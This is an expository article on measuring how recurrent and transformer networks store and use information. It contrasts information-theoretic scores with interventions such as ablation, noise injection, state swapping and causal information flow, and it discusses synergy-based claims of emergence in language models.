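Suppose two networks each receive and store the same two independent fair bits, a and b. At every later step, the first outputs a and the second outputs the exclusive-or (XOR) of a and b. Both states hold 2 bits of information about the past. This amount is calculated without the readout, so it cannot show which stored bits the outputs depend on. Flipping b in the state does show this, because it changes every later output of the second network but none of the first's. The stored b could therefore be removed from the first network without affecting its outputs.

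Someone who had also recorded the outputs could reach the same conclusion here, because all four combinations of a and b occur. But if b equals a in all the data, the state holds two copies of the same bit, and the recordings are identical whichever copy the readout uses. To find out which copy it uses, the researcher has to change one and leave the other alone.

A unit can also affect the output without carrying information about the variable of interest. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one unit carries a message and another, the gate, carries an independent random value that decides whether the message passes. The gate has no information about the message, but removing it changes how strongly the output depends on the message.

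### Erasing, adding noise and swapping

To erase a subspace, a researcher picks some directions in the state and replaces the state's values along them with their averages. The researcher then lets the network continue running and measures how much its loss rises. If the loss does not rise, the tested outputs did not depend on the information in those directions.

This test can miss information that the network uses if the information is stored redundantly. Suppose a network stores its task bit in three units, as −1 or +1, and outputs the sign of their sum. Erasing any one or two of the units leaves every output correct, although the readout uses all three. Loss can also rise when the network doesn't use the erased information. Suppose a unit's value is 4.9 or 5.1, depending on an irrelevant bit, and the readout uses the unit only as a constant of about 5. Setting the unit to zero would ruin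 the outputs even though the network never used the bit. Replacing the value with its average avoids this error, but may put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a particular direction of its state by adding noise along that direction and raising it until the outputs change. The result depends on the spread of activity in that direction, as noise-based estimates of past information do. A memory that resists noise can also look unimportant. If a unit stores a bit as −1 or +1 and the readout takes its sign, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 causes an error only about once in 3.5 million readings, so a test at that noise level would miss the bit even if the network could not work without it.

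Swapping states between histories that share a future avoids artificial states, because the network actually reaches both. In the stream without double zeros, histories ending in 01 and 11 have the same future. If a network keeps the last two inputs, a researcher can take its state after 01, insert it into a run that ended in 11, and feed in the same later inputs. If the forecasts don't change, the network doesn't use the older input to forecast, and that input accounts for 0.667 of the state's 1.333 non-predictive bits. The other 0.667 bits concern the latest input, which the forecasts depend on, so non-predictive information is not necessarily unused.

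To swap states, researchers need to know which histories share a future. They know this for artificial streams but can only estimate it for real data. A swap also shows only that the difference between two states doesn't matter for the continuations they tried. Swapping part of a state can locate the information more precisely, but it may again create a state that the network never reaches.

Zhang and Xu group states that share a future into "predictive fibres", and they specify which futures they test. They trained a GRU, an LSTM and a state space model to predict nine events in a simulated inverted pendulum, such as whether the pole would stay upright for a given time under random control. They ran the simulator from 75 chosen physical states, with 500 trials of each event per state. When they shrank only the directions that the nine readouts do not use, the predictions stayed the same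 to numerical precision, whereas shrinking all directions equally changed them by at least 0.076.

The formal guarantee in this experiment is much weaker than that result. It ensures only that no tested event's probability changes by 0.80 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of trial outcomes required also grows quickly with the number of predictive dimensions, reaching about 10 billion for four dimensions and a margin of 0.25.

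Recordings alone cannot replace such trials. Zhang and Xu prove that if the data include nothing from some region of predictive states, two environments can match on everything recorded and still differ in that region. No statistic computed from the recordings can then show that a change to the state is safe there.

### Causal information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2008, built intervention into the information measure itself. Write do(a) for setting a variable to the value a, as opposed to observing that value. The information flow from A to B, with other variables S held fixed, is

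Σ p(s) p(a | do s) p(b | do a, do s) log2 [p(b | do a, do s) / p*(b | do s)],

where p*(b | do s) is the average of p(b | do a, do s) over the values of A. This has the form of conditional mutual information, with values that the researcher sets in place of values that merely occur.

Suppose the state holds two copies of one bit and the readout uses only the first. The conditional mutual information between the first copy and the output, given the second, is 0 because the output can already be predicted from the second copy. The information flow is 1 bit because setting the first copy sets the output. Ay and Polani also consider an output that copies the bit when the two copies agree and is random when they differ. The copies always agree in the recorded data, so the data are the same as before, but the flow drops to 0.31 bits.

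Another of their examples works as a recurrent network with two units. One unit starts at 0 and the other at 1, and they exchange values at each step. In a second system, each unit inverts its own value at each step. Both systems alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so every measure computed from recordings alone, including transfer entropy and partial information decomposition (PID), gives the same result for both. The flow from one unit to the other is 1 bit in the first system and 0 in the second. Recordings therefore cannot always distinguish storage from transfer.

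The value of information flow depends on which other variables the researcher holds fixed, as *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains. To isolate a direct effect, the researcher must fix enough of them to block every indirect path. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that the measure describes a perturbed system, so it is unclear how much information flows when nobody intervenes. The measure also lacks a chain rule, so the flows from separate units need not add up to the flow from the whole state.

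The formula still averages over values that occur in the data, so a unit whose value never changes there has zero flow, even if changing it would alter every output. Ay and Polani define the measure for finitely many variables with finitely many values. In a state with hundreds of real-valued units, setting them independently would mostly produce combinations that the network never reaches.

### Do information measures predict what an intervention does?

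Venkatesh and colleagues tested this in small feedforward networks. They wanted to reduce a classifier's bias, meaning the information its output carried about a protected attribute such as sex, without losing much accuracy. For each unit, they took the largest value of

I(message; unit | other units in the same layer)

over every choice of the other units, so that information available only from several units together also counted. The message was either the correct label or the protected attribute. They scored each connection by multiplying its unit's value by the absolute size of the connection's weight.

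They trained 100 networks on artificial data, each with three hidden units and differing only in their starting weights. They then removed one connection at a time. Removing connections with higher scores for the label tended to reduce accuracy more, and removing those with higher scores for the attribute tended to reduce bias more, although straight-line fits left much of the variation unexplained. When they gradually weakened the connections or units with the highest ratio of attribute information to label information, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by 2 points. When they used the opposite ratio, bias rose and accuracy fell.

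Some of the relationship for single connections may come from the weights, since removing a large weight tends to matter regardless of what the unit carries. The opposite results for the two ratios are better evidence for the information measure. They also appeared when the researchers weakened whole units, where the score does not include a weight.

Census data gave similar results, but the relationship for single connections largely disappeared in a network with five hidden layers of six units, trained on handwritten digits. A straight line fit the data very poorly, and the correlations were low and not always statistically significant. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single connection has little influence in a network of that size. They also used a faster, correlation-based estimator for this network, which may have contributed. The method would be hard to apply to most recurrent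 states because the number of possible sets of other units to condition on grows exponentially, from 32 for a unit in a layer of six to 2^255 for a unit in a state of 256.

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports a case in which information scores ranked units in the wrong order. The experiment ranked units across two layers of image classifiers and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero first. Removing units with low entropy or low mutual information with the class hurt accuracy more than removing units at random. The paper attributes this to the loss of generic features that deeper layers needed to work out the class. It concludes that scores from different layers differ too much for a joint ranking to test whether they indicate importance.

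### Synergy and ablation in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues paired PID scores with interventions on much larger networks in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (January 2026). Their models were transformers, which look back at earlier tokens through components called attention heads instead of compressing the past into one recurrent state. The results therefore test how well PID scores guide interventions, but they do not describe recurrent memory.

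They recorded the length of each head's output vector at each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they used integrated information decomposition to estimate how much synergy and how much redundancy persisted from one token to the next. They then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. In one model they used experts, subnetworks that process only some of the tokens, instead of heads. Heads in the middle layers ranked as most synergistic. In a model with saved training checkpoints, this pattern was absent early in training and emerged later, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

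Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. On a mathematics benchmark, adding noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads reduced accuracy more than adding noise to random heads. Noise in the most redundant heads had the smallest effect.

The researchers also trained a small mathematics model further while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half or the redundant half, with effect sizes (Hedges' g) of about 1.4 and 5.0 respectively and five runs per condition. Hedges' g divides the difference between averages by the spread between runs, so 5.0 means that the difference was consistent but does not give its size in accuracy points. With supervised training, there was no significant difference. This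 experiment shows which heads are most useful to train, but not what information the model already uses.

The ablations show that the ranking picks out important heads, but not that synergy makes them important. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so the effect could be due to the layer. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would be a better test.

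The definition of synergy is another problem. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the minimum-mutual-information rule (MMI) for redundancy. As in the test for emergence, this rule yields synergy even for two parts that each hold their own random bit and never interact. A high rank may therefore mark heads with steady activity that no other head duplicates. Removing those heads would do more damage than removing duplicated ones, even if no heads combined their information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that a single number per head cannot capture everything its output vector encodes.

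### Should claims of emergence rest on information decomposition?

Researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" for interactions inside a model, for groups of agents that outperform their members, and for people who do better with an AI system than either does alone. Without a shared criterion, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed that behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. A claim can fail this test, and the result does not depend on how a benchmark scores performance.

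They describe five levels of evidence about synergy: detecting it, locating it, identifying its causal role, controlling it and predicting new results. They do not treat a synergy score as proof of a cause. They place the ablations in language models at the causal level and the reinforcement-learning experiment at the control level. Rosas is also an author of the January study, so their endorsement of it is not independent.

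PID needs a lot of data, so one objection is that simpler measures would do. Riedl and Rosas agree that simpler tests can do the measuring, but argue that PID is still needed to specify what those tests measure. A more serious difficulty is that the theory leaves researchers to choose the parts, the target, the timescale and the definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas concede this and recommend checking several choices. But two researchers can follow the proposal correctly and still disagree about whether a system is emergent, which weakens the claim that the proposal provides a common criterion.

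Riedl and Rosas discuss a study in which people improved with AI help even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. A sceptic might say that the AI only prompted them to recall something they already knew. Riedl and Rosas reply that this would be synergy by definition, because the knowledge appeared only when both were involved. This is consistent with PID, but it makes the criterion so flexible that a rival explanation counts as support. Finding synergy would therefore not show that the pair had produced anything new.

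Synergy also does not guarantee good performance. In experiments with groups of ten language-model agents, the interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success, but neither did alone.

### Which comparisons are safe

Many of these problems matter less when a researcher compares two measurements that share the same choices.

| Comparison | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One network at different stages of training | Yes, with the same inputs, target and relative noise | The design and the measurement stay the same |
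| Trained and untrained networks of one design | Yes, under the same conditions | The difference reflects training |
| Networks of different widths | No | More units can hold more bits at the same noise level |
| Networks with different activation scales and the same absolute noise | No | Noise hides more of the smaller activations |
| Units in different layers | No | Typical values differ between layers |
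| Results from different PID definitions | No | The same data can give different amounts of synergy |

Comparing checkpoints can mislead even within one network, because its activations may grow during training. Fixed noise would then hide less of the state at each later checkpoint, and the network would appear to hold more information about the past even if it had stored nothing new.

When conditions differ, Riedl and Rosas recommend dividing synergy by the target's entropy or by the total information, or comparing ranks, with a separate shuffled control for each condition. This helps with differences in total information but does not make two definitions of synergy equivalent. For networks of different widths, a researcher can instead compare the effects of interventions, such as how often swapping the states of two histories with different cues changes the final choice, since that frequency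 means the same thing for 50 units as for 500.
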